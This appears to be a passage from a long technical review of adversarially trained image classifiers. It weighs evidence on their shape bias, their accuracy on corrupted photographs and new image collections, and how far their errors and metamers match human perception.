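On the cue-conflict images, the robust models as a group preferred shape much more than the standard network did (p = 0.00005). On REFINED-BIAS, their preference did not clearly differ from the standard network's (p = 0.489), and their average sensitivities to shape (0.538) and texture (0.528) were both slightly lower.

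The old ratio can be misleading. In the network with the largest L2 budget, shape bias more than tripled, but by the new measure, sensitivity to shape fell by 23%, twice the relative fall in sensitivity to texture.

The 12 models also differ too much for "no effect" to describe them well, and averaging them hides the differences. The two with the smallest budgets were clearly more sensitive to shape than the standard network, while the one with the largest L2 budget was clearly less so. But the model with an L2 budget of 0.1, the next smallest, was also clearly less sensitive, at 0.509, so the results do not fit a simple pattern in which a little adversarial training improves the use of shape and a lot of it does harm. There was only one network for each budget, so some of these differences may come from the particular training run.

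A bigger problem is that the result can't independently confirm that adversarial training leaves the preference for shape or texture unchanged, because Kim and colleagues used that assumption to test their benchmark. They made it before the comparison, reasoning that adversarial training makes models robust to imperceptible changes and does not directly improve the perception of either shape or texture. They also expected four other kinds of training, such as training on stylised pictures, to increase the preference for shape. REFINED-BIAS matched all five expectations, and they present this as evidence that the benchmark works. The first view gives a reason to doubt the assumption about adversarial training, since training against invisible changes removes the reward for using fine texture.

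The finding also depends on the choice of classes and test. When Kim and colleagues repeated their test with classes that lack a distinctive shape or texture, adversarial training did change the preference (p = 0.006), and the four methods meant to promote shape had no significant effect. They take this as a reason to use distinctive classes. It may be a good reason, but most objects are less distinctive than an hourglass. In their comparison with other tests, adversarial training significantly changed the preference on the test by Burgert and colleagues but not on the one by Tartaglini and colleagues.

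The kind of picture used may explain part of the conflict with the earlier studies. Chen and colleagues' robust models did better on filled silhouettes and black-and-white pictures, in which an object is a large solid region, whereas REFINED-BIAS uses thin white lines. A model that has learned to ignore fine detail could well recognise a clock from its filled shape but not from a line drawing. Testing the same 12 models on both kinds of picture, with the same classes and score, would show whether this explanation is right.

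### What a preference for shape is worth

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that recognising objects by shape would make networks more accurate and more robust to distortion. They trained their best network on stylised and ordinary pictures together, then on ordinary ones alone. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 76.7% and a standard object-detection score from 70.7 to 75.1. But Kim and colleagues measured this network's shape bias at 23%, practically the same as the standard network's. So the stylised pictures helped, but probably not by leaving the network with a stronger preference for shape.

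The relation between shape bias and accuracy depends on whether the networks being compared differ in training or in architecture. Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training and found that those with a stronger texture preference on the cue-conflict images were more accurate on ImageNet, in line with earlier work by Gavrikov and Keuper (2024). When they compared different architectures with the same training, the networks that preferred shape were more accurate. Since 12 of the 32 ResNet-50s were robust models, with high shape bias and reduced accuracy, the first pattern may largely reflect the accuracy lost through adversarial training. When shape and texture sensitivity were measured separately, the more accurate ResNet-50s scored higher on both. Burgert and colleagues cite Gavrikov and Keuper for the broader conclusion that neither bias reliably predicts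 how well a model generalises.

A network can also come to prefer shape without adversarial training. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a "developmental visual diet", in which pictures start blurred, pale and low in contrast and gradually become clearer, as an infant's vision does. These networks had a higher shape bias than a robust model. Removing fine detail early in training may therefore have much of the effect of adversarial training, which makes that detail unreliable.

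The evidence that robust models depend less on fine texture is fairly strong, because tests on stylised, saturated and black-and-white pictures all support it, and these tests measure accuracy rather than a ratio. The evidence that they recognise shape better is weaker. They gain on silhouettes but not consistently on line drawings, they lose more than standard models when colours are reversed, and strong adversarial training seems to leave them with fewer detectors for whole objects. A preference for large, high-contrast regions would explain most of these results, even if the models had learned nothing about how an object's parts fit together. To test whether they have learned this, researchers could keep every part of a rifle intact but attach the barrel to the wrong end of the stock. A classifier that relies on how the parts are arranged should become much less confident, while one that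 only detects a barrel and a stock should be almost as confident as before.

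## Accuracy on corrupted photographs and new image collections

Fog, a cheap camera or a new source of pictures can change a classifier's inputs without anyone trying to fool it. If adversarial training improves a classifier's understanding of objects, it should help with these changes too. However, adversarially trained models start at a disadvantage because they are usually less accurate on unmodified images.

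### The cost on ordinary photographs

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this handicap for 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024. It compared nearly all of them with the same network trained without attacks, or with a similar network if nobody had published a figure for the same one. The last column includes only exact matches.

| Pictures and training budget | Models | Average clean accuracy | Difference from standard model, points | Exact matches only |
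|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The reference accuracies come from other people's papers and model collections, so differences in training recipes account for some of the gap. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the first row also used extra training data, which probably makes the loss in accuracy look smaller than it is. On ImageNet, individual models ranged from 20.5 points below the standard model to 0.4 points above it. The most robust ImageNet model classified 78.8% of ordinary photographs correctly and 62.1% under attack.

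### Noise, blur and fog

Corrupted collections such as CIFAR-10-C contain ordinary test pictures altered by noise, blur, simulated weather and digital distortions at five strengths. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), found that adversarial training made networks more accurate on noise and many kinds of blur but less accurate on fog and reduced contrast. With the strongest reduction in contrast, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.7% for the standard model and 55.3% for the adversarially trained one. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), attribute this pattern to the spatial frequencies that each corruption changes.

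Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture, as brightness does between sky and ground, and high-frequency waves vary from one pixel to the next. For example, a row of eight pixels with brightness 90, 110, 90, 110, 190, 210, 190, 210 combines a broad step from 100 to 200 with a fine pattern that alternates by 10 in each direction. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, so it removes the fine pattern and leaves most of the step. Halving the contrast moves every pixel halfway towards the average of 150, which changes each level of the step by 25 but the fine pattern by only 5. Fog also acts mainly on the broad variations. Random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but photographs have most of their strength at low frequencies, so noise does relatively more damage to fine detail.

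An attacker with an L∞ budget of 8 could shrink the fine pattern from 10 to 2 but could only reduce the step from 100 to 84. Adversarial training therefore makes the network rely more on the step. The network then performs better when noise or blur spoils the fine pattern, but it has less other information to use when fog weakens the step.

To test this, Yin and colleagues added a single wave pattern of fixed L2 size to each CIFAR-10 picture. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The robust network did much better at high frequencies and somewhat worse at the lowest ones. With random noise restricted to the lowest frequencies, the standard network made fewer than half as many errors as the robust one.

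They also trained a network without adversarial examples, with a filter in front of it that removed high frequencies from every picture. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five corruption strengths.

| Test pictures | Standard | Robust | Trained behind a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 89.3% |
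| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 69.2% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 83.0% |

The filter produced the same pattern of gains and losses as the robust model, with a higher average. A fixed filter contains no information about objects, so a gain on noise and blur is weak evidence that adversarial training has helped a network learn anything about them.

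The robust model was already less accurate than the standard model on clean images, which explains part of its deficit on corrupted ones. Fog lowered its accuracy by 15 points from its clean score and the standard model's by 6, so fog did hurt it more. Reduced contrast lowered its accuracy by 10 points and the standard model's by 14, so its lower average score on contrast reflects its lower clean accuracy. However, the result of Ford and colleagues suggests that very strong reductions in contrast can be a problem in themselves.

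Whether the robust model did better overall depends on how the results are averaged. Its average accuracy was 3.7 points higher than the standard model's, but its mean corruption error was 8% worse. This measure divides a model's error rate on each corruption by the standard model's and then averages the ratios. On brightness, the robust model's error rate was 13.0%, compared with 5.1% for the standard model, a ratio of 2.6. On glass blur, it was 19.8%, compared with 43.2%, a ratio of 0.46. In percentage points, the improvement on glass blur is three times as large as the loss on brightness, but the ratios give the loss more weight.

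The frequency account also fails in some cases. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that had the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of the information in photographs. Attacks also exploit more than fine detail. Against the robust model, PGD produced changes with a frequency mix like that of natural photographs.

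This last result offers another explanation for the recognisable snouts and outlines in robust models' gradients. People who design tools to visualise what a network responds to often favour low frequencies on purpose, because this makes the images look more meaningful. Yin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that adversarial training may have the same effect. If so, some of the visual evidence for the first view shows only that the gradients are smoother, not that the network uses better features.

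### Why errors in noise and errors under attack go together

Ford and colleagues argue that a classifier that makes errors in random noise must also have adversarial examples close by. The simplest case is a flat boundary between two classes. Suppose that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every pixel value pushes a CIFAR-10 picture across the boundary 1% of the time. Only the part of the noise directed toward the boundary matters, and a normal variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the boundary is 0.233 away. The noise has an L2 size of about 5.5 because it is spread over 3,072 pixel values. An attacker who changes the picture only in the direction of the boundary needs a change about 24 times smaller than the noise.

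By the same arithmetic, if adversarial training moves the boundary to a distance of 0.5, the error rate in this noise falls below one in a million. Real boundaries are curved and the actual gains are much smaller, but the calculation explains how training on tiny changes can help against much larger random ones. It gives no reason to expect the training to help with fog, because fog changes a picture in a consistent direction.

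Training on noise doesn't completely solve the problem either. Ford and colleagues measured how often noise still fooled networks trained on it, and found that the networks misclassified some noisy versions of most test pictures, rather than of only a few difficult ones.

### Small budgets work better against corruptions

Most tests of robust models on corrupted pictures used models trained for the usual attack budgets, but Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) varied the budget in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*. On CIFAR-10-C, a standard ResNet-18 was about 74.5% accurate. Adversarial training with the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 lowered accuracy slightly, to 73.8%, but a budget of 1/255 raised it to 82.7%. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) similarly reports that accuracy on almost all CIFAR-10-C corruptions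 fell once the budget exceeded 1/255 or 2/255.

Kireev and colleagues attribute the optimum to two opposing effects. Training against attacks makes the network less sensitive to corruption, but large perturbation budgets lower its accuracy on clean images, and its accuracy on corrupted images falls as well. They also compared small-budget training with other methods, tuning each for the highest accuracy on corrupted images. ImageNet-100 contains a tenth of ImageNet's classes.

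| Training of ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| Random noise on half of the pictures | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| AugMix with a consistency penalty | 95.0% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 59.3% |

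Adversarial training improved accuracy much more on small photographs than on larger ones, where it hardly helped at all. AugMix, which mixes altered copies of a picture, did better on both without using adversarial examples. The consistency penalty in the last row discourages a network from giving different answers to different copies of the same picture.

Training with random noise also beat adversarial training on average, but the corruptions include several kinds of noise, so this comparison favours noise training. When Kireev and colleagues compared the methods on each group of corruptions, noise training that altered every picture lowered accuracy on weather and digital distortions. L2 adversarial training raised accuracy on all four groups, though not on fog or contrast individually. Networks trained only on noisy pictures also adapted to one strength of noise and had a higher loss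 when the noise was weaker. Adversarial training avoids this because the attack can make changes of any size up to a set limit.

AdvProp, which keeps separate normalisation layers for attacked pictures, reached 82.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 82.7% for ordinary L∞ training. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 1.4 points higher. For the network tested, most of AdvProp's advantage on corrupted pictures seems to come from using a suitably weak attack rather than the separate layers.

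On CIFAR-10-C, small-budget L∞ training reduced the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy from 16.6% to 10.8%. But this gap also shrinks when a network's confidence falls on every prediction, and Croce and colleagues found that the robust models on their leaderboard were markedly underconfident.

### Does corrupted accuracy simply follow clean accuracy?

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust models and confirmed Moayeri and colleagues' finding that accuracy on corrupted pictures roughly follows clean accuracy. For most kinds of shift, including many corruptions, a linear fit on clean accuracy explained more than 90% of the variation in shifted accuracy between models. The fit was weaker for some shifts, including noise, fog and contrast.

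At first sight this contradicts Yin and colleagues, who found large gains and losses that clean accuracy does not predict. But the line describes differences among robust models, and a benefit that all of them share cannot show up in it. Li and colleagues suggest that the shared benefit may even be what makes the line fit. Among standard models, which *Accuracy on the Line* had tested earlier, clean accuracy explained almost none of the differences under Gaussian and shot noise, because noise damages some standard models far more than others. Among robust models it explained about 80%. Adversarial training seems to remove much of this erratic damage, and what remains depends mostly on how good the classifier was to begin with. (The comparison is approximate, since *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) rescaled its accuracies before fitting a line and Li and colleagues did not.)

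The choice of budget also affects how corrupted accuracy relates to clean accuracy. Between a budget of zero and 1/255, Kireev and colleagues' network gained 8 points on corrupted pictures and lost 2 on clean ones. At larger budgets, both accuracies fell. In a collection of models trained mostly at 8/255, corrupted accuracy will appear to follow clean accuracy, because few of the models were trained at the small budgets where the two move in opposite directions. Averaging over corruptions hides more of the effect, because gains on noise cancel losses on fog.

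### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed effective robustness as a way to correct for clean accuracy. They plot the clean and shifted accuracies of many standard models, fit a line, and measure a model's distance above it:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted pictures − accuracy predicted from clean accuracy

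Suppose a robust model has 60% clean accuracy and scores 52% on a new collection. If standard models with 60% clean accuracy typically score 48% on that collection, the robust model's effective robustness is 4 points. A standard model with 76% clean accuracy might have an effective robustness of zero but still classify the new pictures more accurately, scoring 66%.

Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted images minus that of the same model without the special training. If the 76% model is the standard version of the robust model, relative robustness is 52 − 66 = −14 points. They consider a method useful only if both numbers are positive.

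The line is straight only after each accuracy p is converted to ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where gains are harder to make. In the example, the new collection lowers this value by about 0.49 for standard models, whether they start at 60% or at 76%. On the ordinary scale, the same shift lowers accuracy by 12 points for the model that starts at 60% and by 10 points for the one that starts at 76%.

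The prediction also depends on which test set is used to measure clean accuracy. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) calls Taori and colleagues' version "single-ID" because it uses only one test set from the training distribution. This choice matters less when the robust and standard models were trained on the same photographs, as most of those below were.

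### Results on new collections

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 trained or designed to be more robust. Their main test collections contain unaltered photographs or video frames, so no formula describes how these images differ from ImageNet's.

ImageNetV2 is a test set collected by repeating the procedure that produced the original ImageNet test pictures. Nearly every model was less accurate on it, although people do about equally well on both sets. Standard models lay almost exactly on the line relating accuracy on the two sets, and robust models hardly rose above it. Among models with nonstandard training, effective robustness under PGD attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so resistance to attack barely predicted accuracy on new photographs.

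In Taori and colleagues' test, clean accuracy was again a good predictor of accuracy on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data. Moayeri and colleagues later found that robust models were less accurate on ObjectNet than their clean accuracy predicted.

A third kind of test used single frames from videos. A few robust models scored above the line on YTBB-Robust, one of the two video collections, but the line fitted the results less well there, partly because the collection's categories match ImageNet's poorly.

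Robust models did better when Taori and colleagues scored each model on the worst of several nearly identical video frames. Their average effective robustness was 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on the other. Differences between neighbouring frames look small to people, as adversarial changes do, so one would most expect the benefits of adversarial training to carry over here. But among ResNet-50s, average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points. The robust models lost less accuracy between frames, but their initial accuracy was so much lower that their standard counterparts still classified more of the worst frames correctly.

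ImageNet-A is a poor test of robust models from that period. It contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, and models with lower clean accuracy than that network score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among models with higher clean accuracy, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Most robust models were less accurate than the ResNet-50 on clean images, so their low scores largely result from how the collection was made.

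Adversarial training helped most clearly on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. A PGD-trained network with layers that smooth its internal features had an effective robustness of 22.7 points. Its relative robustness was 5.7 points, so it recognised more renditions than its standard counterpart despite being less accurate on clean images. A model trained with AdvProp had an effective robustness of 7.5 points and the highest accuracy of any model trained without extra data, 57.8%.

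Renditions usually lack the fine texture of a photograph, so this result fits the evidence that robust models depend less on texture. It is also the best evidence among these collections for the first view, because the differences between a painting of a dog and a photograph of one are unlike any small change to pixels. But the smoothing layers may have contributed to the gain, and not all adversarially trained networks show it. Kireev and colleagues' scored 33.2% on the renditions in ImageNet-100's classes, the same as their standard network. Kireev and colleagues had chosen very small budgets to suit the corruptions, and these may be too small to change how much a network relies on texture.

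These comparisons are several years old. According to Bunzel, the average clean accuracy of newly published robust ImageNet models rose from 60.3% in 2020 to 77.4% in 2024. With higher clean accuracy and the same effective robustness on video frames, a recent robust model could be more accurate on those frames than a standard model, but confirming this would require repeating the tests.

### Attacks on pictures that have already shifted

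A classifier in a car may face fog and an attacker at the same time, so OODRobustBench also attacks images that differ from the training data. These include corrupted photographs and new collections, such as CIFAR-10.1 for CIFAR-10 and ObjectNet for ImageNet. On these images, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ attacks, 20 points for those trained against L2 attacks and 27 points for ImageNet models. The most robust models lost the most. One of the best CIFAR-10 models dropped from 70.7% to 44.4%, while an older one dropped from 43.3% to 25.3%.

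Li and colleagues extrapolated the linear trends across their 706 models and predicted that a model with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary pictures would have robust accuracy of only 66%, 71% and 43% on shifted pictures in the three settings. For fog on ImageNet, a 10-point gain in robust accuracy on clear pictures came with a gain of about 1 point on foggy ones. The predicted limits assume that future methods will follow the same trends, which is far from certain, but they suggest that the resistance to attack taught by current methods is partly specific to the training pictures.

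Resistance also carried over unevenly to other attacks. Robust accuracy under one norm was a fairly good predictor of accuracy under another norm or against larger changes. But it had almost no relation to accuracy against an attack that bends the image slightly, at least for CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ changes.

Conversely, it is easy to find classifiers that are accurate on shifted pictures but don't resist attack. Li and colleagues tested two methods from the top of RobustBench's separate leaderboard for corruptions, CARD-Deck and PLAT (from Kireev and colleagues).

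| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted pictures | Robust accuracy, ordinary pictures | Robust accuracy, shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

PLAT uses the same network design as the PGD-trained model. It is 16 points more accurate on shifted images but has no defence against the usual attack. That makes it clearly the better choice for bad weather and unfamiliar cameras, but unusable where an attack is expected.

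## Whether robust classifiers fail where people fail

The PGD-trained model in that comparison still misclassifies about half of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures after an attacker alters them. How much these failures count against adversarial training depends partly on what the altered pictures look like to people. If an attacker can get the answer "cat" only by making a dog look like a cat, the label copied from the original picture no longer fits, and the model's answer is reasonable. Moving the failures to such pictures would be progress in itself, and the second view would be much weaker. But if people still see a dog, the model has a weakness that they do not share.

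A model can also disagree with a person in the opposite way, by treating two pictures as the same when the person sees different things in them. Adversarial training could reduce one kind of disagreement and not the other, so both need testing.

### Digits that people might misread too

Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier against L∞ changes of up to 0.3, then attacked it with L2 changes. Its accuracy stayed quite good even at an L2 budget of 4.5. They printed some successful attacks with a budget of 4 and remarked that the changes were large enough to make people misread the digits too. A budget of 4 is enough to switch 16 of the picture's 784 pixels between black and white (√16 = 4), which can break a stroke or add a short one.

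This is suggestive, but Mądry and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, and the way their network resists attacks makes the example less convincing. They found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each of which rescaled the picture and set every pixel below some threshold to zero. This erases small changes to dark pixels, but it also erases the gradient at those pixels, which PGD needs to find larger changes that would work. The attack may have made large, visible changes only because it could not find smaller ones. Tramèr and Boneh found the same gradient masking in another digit model.

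### Photographs altered until people change their answers

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested people with photographs. They had reason to expect people and robust models to agree, because in earlier recordings from primate visual cortex, cells were about as sensitive to small, well-chosen image changes as the units in a robust model's deep layers.

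The study used four ResNet50s, a standard one and three robust ones trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. It used PGD to search for the change to a photograph of, say, a dog that would most reduce one model's confidence in "dog" or most raise its confidence in a chosen class, such as "crab". The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each altered picture for 200 milliseconds and then had unlimited time to choose one of nine animals. The study corrected each person's results for inattention, which it measured with easy trials showing a circle or a triangle.

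Most of the attacks had L2 budgets of up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs typically lie about 130 apart, so an altered picture stays much closer to its original than it typically is to another photograph. Gaziv and colleagues chose 30 because they estimated that random changes up to this size leave people's answers stable. Such changes are still visible, though. Spread evenly over the picture, an L2 change of 30 shifts each value by about 20 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, ten times as much as the common training budget of 3 allows.

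Attacks on the standard model hardly affected people. But when the attack used the model trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal at an attack budget of 30. The size of the changes can't explain this, since random changes and attacks on the standard model had the same limit. Short viewing time doesn't seem to explain it either, because varying it between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

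The attack could also steer people towards a particular answer. At the same budget, people chose the target animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, scaled down to fit the budget, had no such effect. The attack also worked with other starting pictures. People chose the target 51% of the time for new kinds of pictures of the same animals, 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and 70% for random noise.

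A larger training budget did not always bring the model closer to people. Attacks on the model trained with a budget of 3 were the most effective at changing people's answers, followed by those on the model trained with 10, which were somewhat less effective, and 1, which were much less effective. Attacks on models trained against L∞ changes were clearly worse at steering people's answers than attacks on models trained against L2 changes.

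These results strongly support the first view. At a budget of 30, robust accuracy would often count an answer as an error even though most people would give the same answer. But images had to be changed about twice as much to alter people's answers as often as those of a second robust model of the same kind. At budgets between those two levels, the model makes errors that people mostly do not. Even with the most effective attack, the chance of people choosing the target rose above 10% only at a budget of about 9, so people would probably still not share almost any of the model's errors at the usual budget of 3.

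The experiment also tests agreement in only one direction, because a model chose every change. Attacks on a model can change people's answers too, even if the model misses many distinctions that matter to them. Suppose a model recognised frogs by their wet green skin and ignored their legs. An attack on it might paint such skin onto a dog, and people might well answer "frog". But replacing a frog's legs with a bird's wouldn't change the model's answer. Gaziv and colleagues do not claim that robust models find every small change that would alter what people see.

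### How much do forced choices prove?

People in this experiment had to choose one of nine animals even if the picture looked like none of them. When the attack started from noise, they chose the target animal more often than with any other starting picture, although the attack often failed to produce a convincing picture of some of the animals. They may have chosen the target because the other animals fit even less well.

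Researchers had already disagreed about whether people can predict how a machine will label images made to fool it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people reliably could, with examples ranging from television-like static to altered photographs and 3D objects. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found only weak agreement between people and machines, and it varied a lot from person to person and from image to image. They attributed much of it to people making educated guesses from superficial features, such as colour, when there were only a few answers to choose from. After they controlled for the choice of images and answers, among other things, agreement fell to near chance.

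Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) designed the experiments in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* to rule out some of these explanations. They first briefly showed 38 people pictures altered by up to 32 brightness levels. People made more errors when the attack was in its proper place than when it was upside down. But the attack might have hidden important parts of the object, so the main experiments used smaller changes, between 2 and 16 levels. In each, about 390 people compared two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit.

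| The two versions of a photograph | Question | Predicted choices above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Altered to raise or lower networks' confidence in the true class | Which looks more like the true class? | 3 to 5 points |
| Altered towards another class, or with the same alteration mirrored | Which looks more like the other class? | 5 to 7 points |
| Altered towards one wrong class or towards another | Which looks more like the first class? (or the second) | 5 to 7 points |

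The last comparison is the hardest to explain away. People who preferred the sharper or less distorted version would choose the same picture whichever question they were asked, but the participants' choices changed with the question. They may still have relied on something superficial, such as a faint patch of fur-like texture, but the attack would have added that feature because it also influenced the networks.

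The effect on people was small. In the last experiment, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time with changes of 2 levels, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to make the attack. Even at 16 levels, people made few errors when classifying a single altered picture.

A change of 16 levels can have an L2 size of about 28 on these pictures, close to the 30 that Gaziv and colleagues used to change 90% of people's answers. The comparison is rough because the tasks and pictures were different, but it is consistent with their finding that attacks with the same size limit had very different effects depending on whether they used a robust or a standard model.

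These results suggest that people respond to some of the cues that attacks exploit but give them very little weight. The first view, which holds that people do not use these cues, therefore needs a small correction. The results also fit the proposal by Springer and colleagues that many non-robust features correspond to small details of things people see.

Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with one based on self-attention, the mechanism in transformers that lets every part of a picture directly influence every other part. Both had about 86% accuracy on ImageNet. When people had to choose which network's attack looked like the target class, they picked the self-attention network's more often. Its attacks contained more edges, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with that difference. The study did not compare standard and adversarial training, but it shows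 that changing a network's design alone can make its errors somewhat more meaningful to people.

### Pictures that a model cannot tell apart

People and models can also disagree in the opposite way, when pictures look very different to people but not to a model. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues call such pictures model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). The name comes from colour vision, where metamers are different mixtures of light that look identical because they produce the same response in the eye. If a layer of a network recorded only the sum of two pixels, the pairs (100, 200) and (150, 150) would be metamers for that layer.

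To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues record the values that a photograph produces at one stage of a network. They then start from random noise and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same values at that stage. All later stages match too, so the network gives both pictures the same label. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt their training pictures in much the same way, but started from photographs. If the network discards only information that people also ignore, a metamer of a dog should still look like a dog.

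In ten standard vision networks, the later the stage a metamer came from, the less well people recognised it. For the last stages, people did little better than guessing among 16 categories, and many of the pictures looked like noise. Networks trained without labels had almost the same problem. So did networks trained on stylised pictures to rely more on shape, which shows that a network can prefer shape to texture and still ignore very different things from people.

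Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained models with different designs and budgets, and people recognised the metamers of all five better than those of standard models. Training on random changes of the same size as the attacks had no comparable benefit, which shows that the direction of the changes matters, not just the extra variety in the training pictures. The AdvProp experiments lacked this control. Even so, people could not fully recognise any robust model's late-stage metamers, and having only 16 categories to choose from probably makes the results look better than they are.

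Yin and colleagues suggested that robust models' gradients look meaningful merely because they are smooth. In another control, relevant to this suggestion, Feather and colleagues made new metamers for a standard AlexNet with an added penalty for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. People recognised these smoother pictures better than the original metamers, but not as well as those of a robust AlexNet. Smoothness therefore seems to account for some, but not all, of the improvement.

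Tests in which people identified spoken words gave similar results for speech-recognition networks. Attacking the sound wave during training made metamers from four of five networks easier for people to recognise. Attacking a simulation of the inner ear's response worked even better, so the benefit of adversarial training again depended on how researchers used the attacks.

### Does robustness itself explain the improvement?

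If resisting attacks makes a model's metamers easier for people to recognise, the most robust models should have the most recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision models, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but this came mostly from the difference between models with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (p = 0.099). With so few models, this doesn't rule out a moderate relation, but robust accuracy is a poor guide to which robust model is most like people.

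A comparison of two modified AlexNets supports this. Networks often shrink their internal grids by keeping only some of the values. This can make a fine pattern look like a coarser one, an error called aliasing. To reduce aliasing, one AlexNet blurred its grids before shrinking them. The other began with fixed filters modelled on the brain's primary visual area and was trained with noise in its responses. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the first network's metamers much better. The improvement was mostly at intermediate stages, and metamers from its last stages remained hard to recognise.

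Accuracy on ImageNet-C's corrupted pictures was no better a guide to how well people recognised a model's metamers. Across the 26 models, the correlation was −0.16, which was not significant. A model that classifies blurred and noisy pictures accurately may therefore still discard information that people need to recognise objects.

Most other networks could not recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet50, but they did much better with those of robust ResNet50s. In general, people found a network's metamers easier to recognise when other networks did too. Feather and colleagues conclude that each standard network ignores some differences in ways peculiar to that network, and that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities. Similarly, Crawford and colleagues found that robust models resist attacks on faults specific to a single network. Removing such faults is an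 improvement, but it does not necessarily give a network a better grasp of what makes something a dog.

The metamer test can rule out a close match with people but cannot establish one. A network that copied its input would pass, because its only metamer would be the original photograph. Some robust models did more than copy, since their late-stage metamers looked different from the original but still showed a recognisable object.

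The improvement also doesn't rule out the excessive invariance of robust digit models. Metamers made from noise are unlikely to include the small changes that matter most near a class boundary, so a model could do well on this test and still keep its old label after the correct one has changed.

### Recent measures of human likeness

A more literal test of whether a model fails where people fail is to show both the same difficult pictures and compare which ones they get wrong. Simple agreement is misleading, because two observers who are each right 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of the pictures by chance. A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

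κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A person and a model agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 80% of the pictures, κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which is close to the typical value of 0.39 for two people. A model can reach that value while giving different wrong answers from people, because κ depends only on whether each answer is right.

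*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people in six ways, one of which is error consistency on altered pictures. The others cover judgements of similarity and gloss, uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, the choice between shape and texture, and the regions that people find most useful for recognising an object. The models learn both to classify pictures and to assign high probability to realistic ones. A number α sets the balance, from classification alone at 0 to realism alone at 1.

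On each of the six tests, the model closest to people used a mixture of the two aims. The best value of α ranged from 0.3 for the useful regions to 0.8 for uncertainty, so a model that was more like people in one respect was not necessarily more like them in another. Likewise, a robust model that does well on metamers or shape bias may not do well on the other tests.

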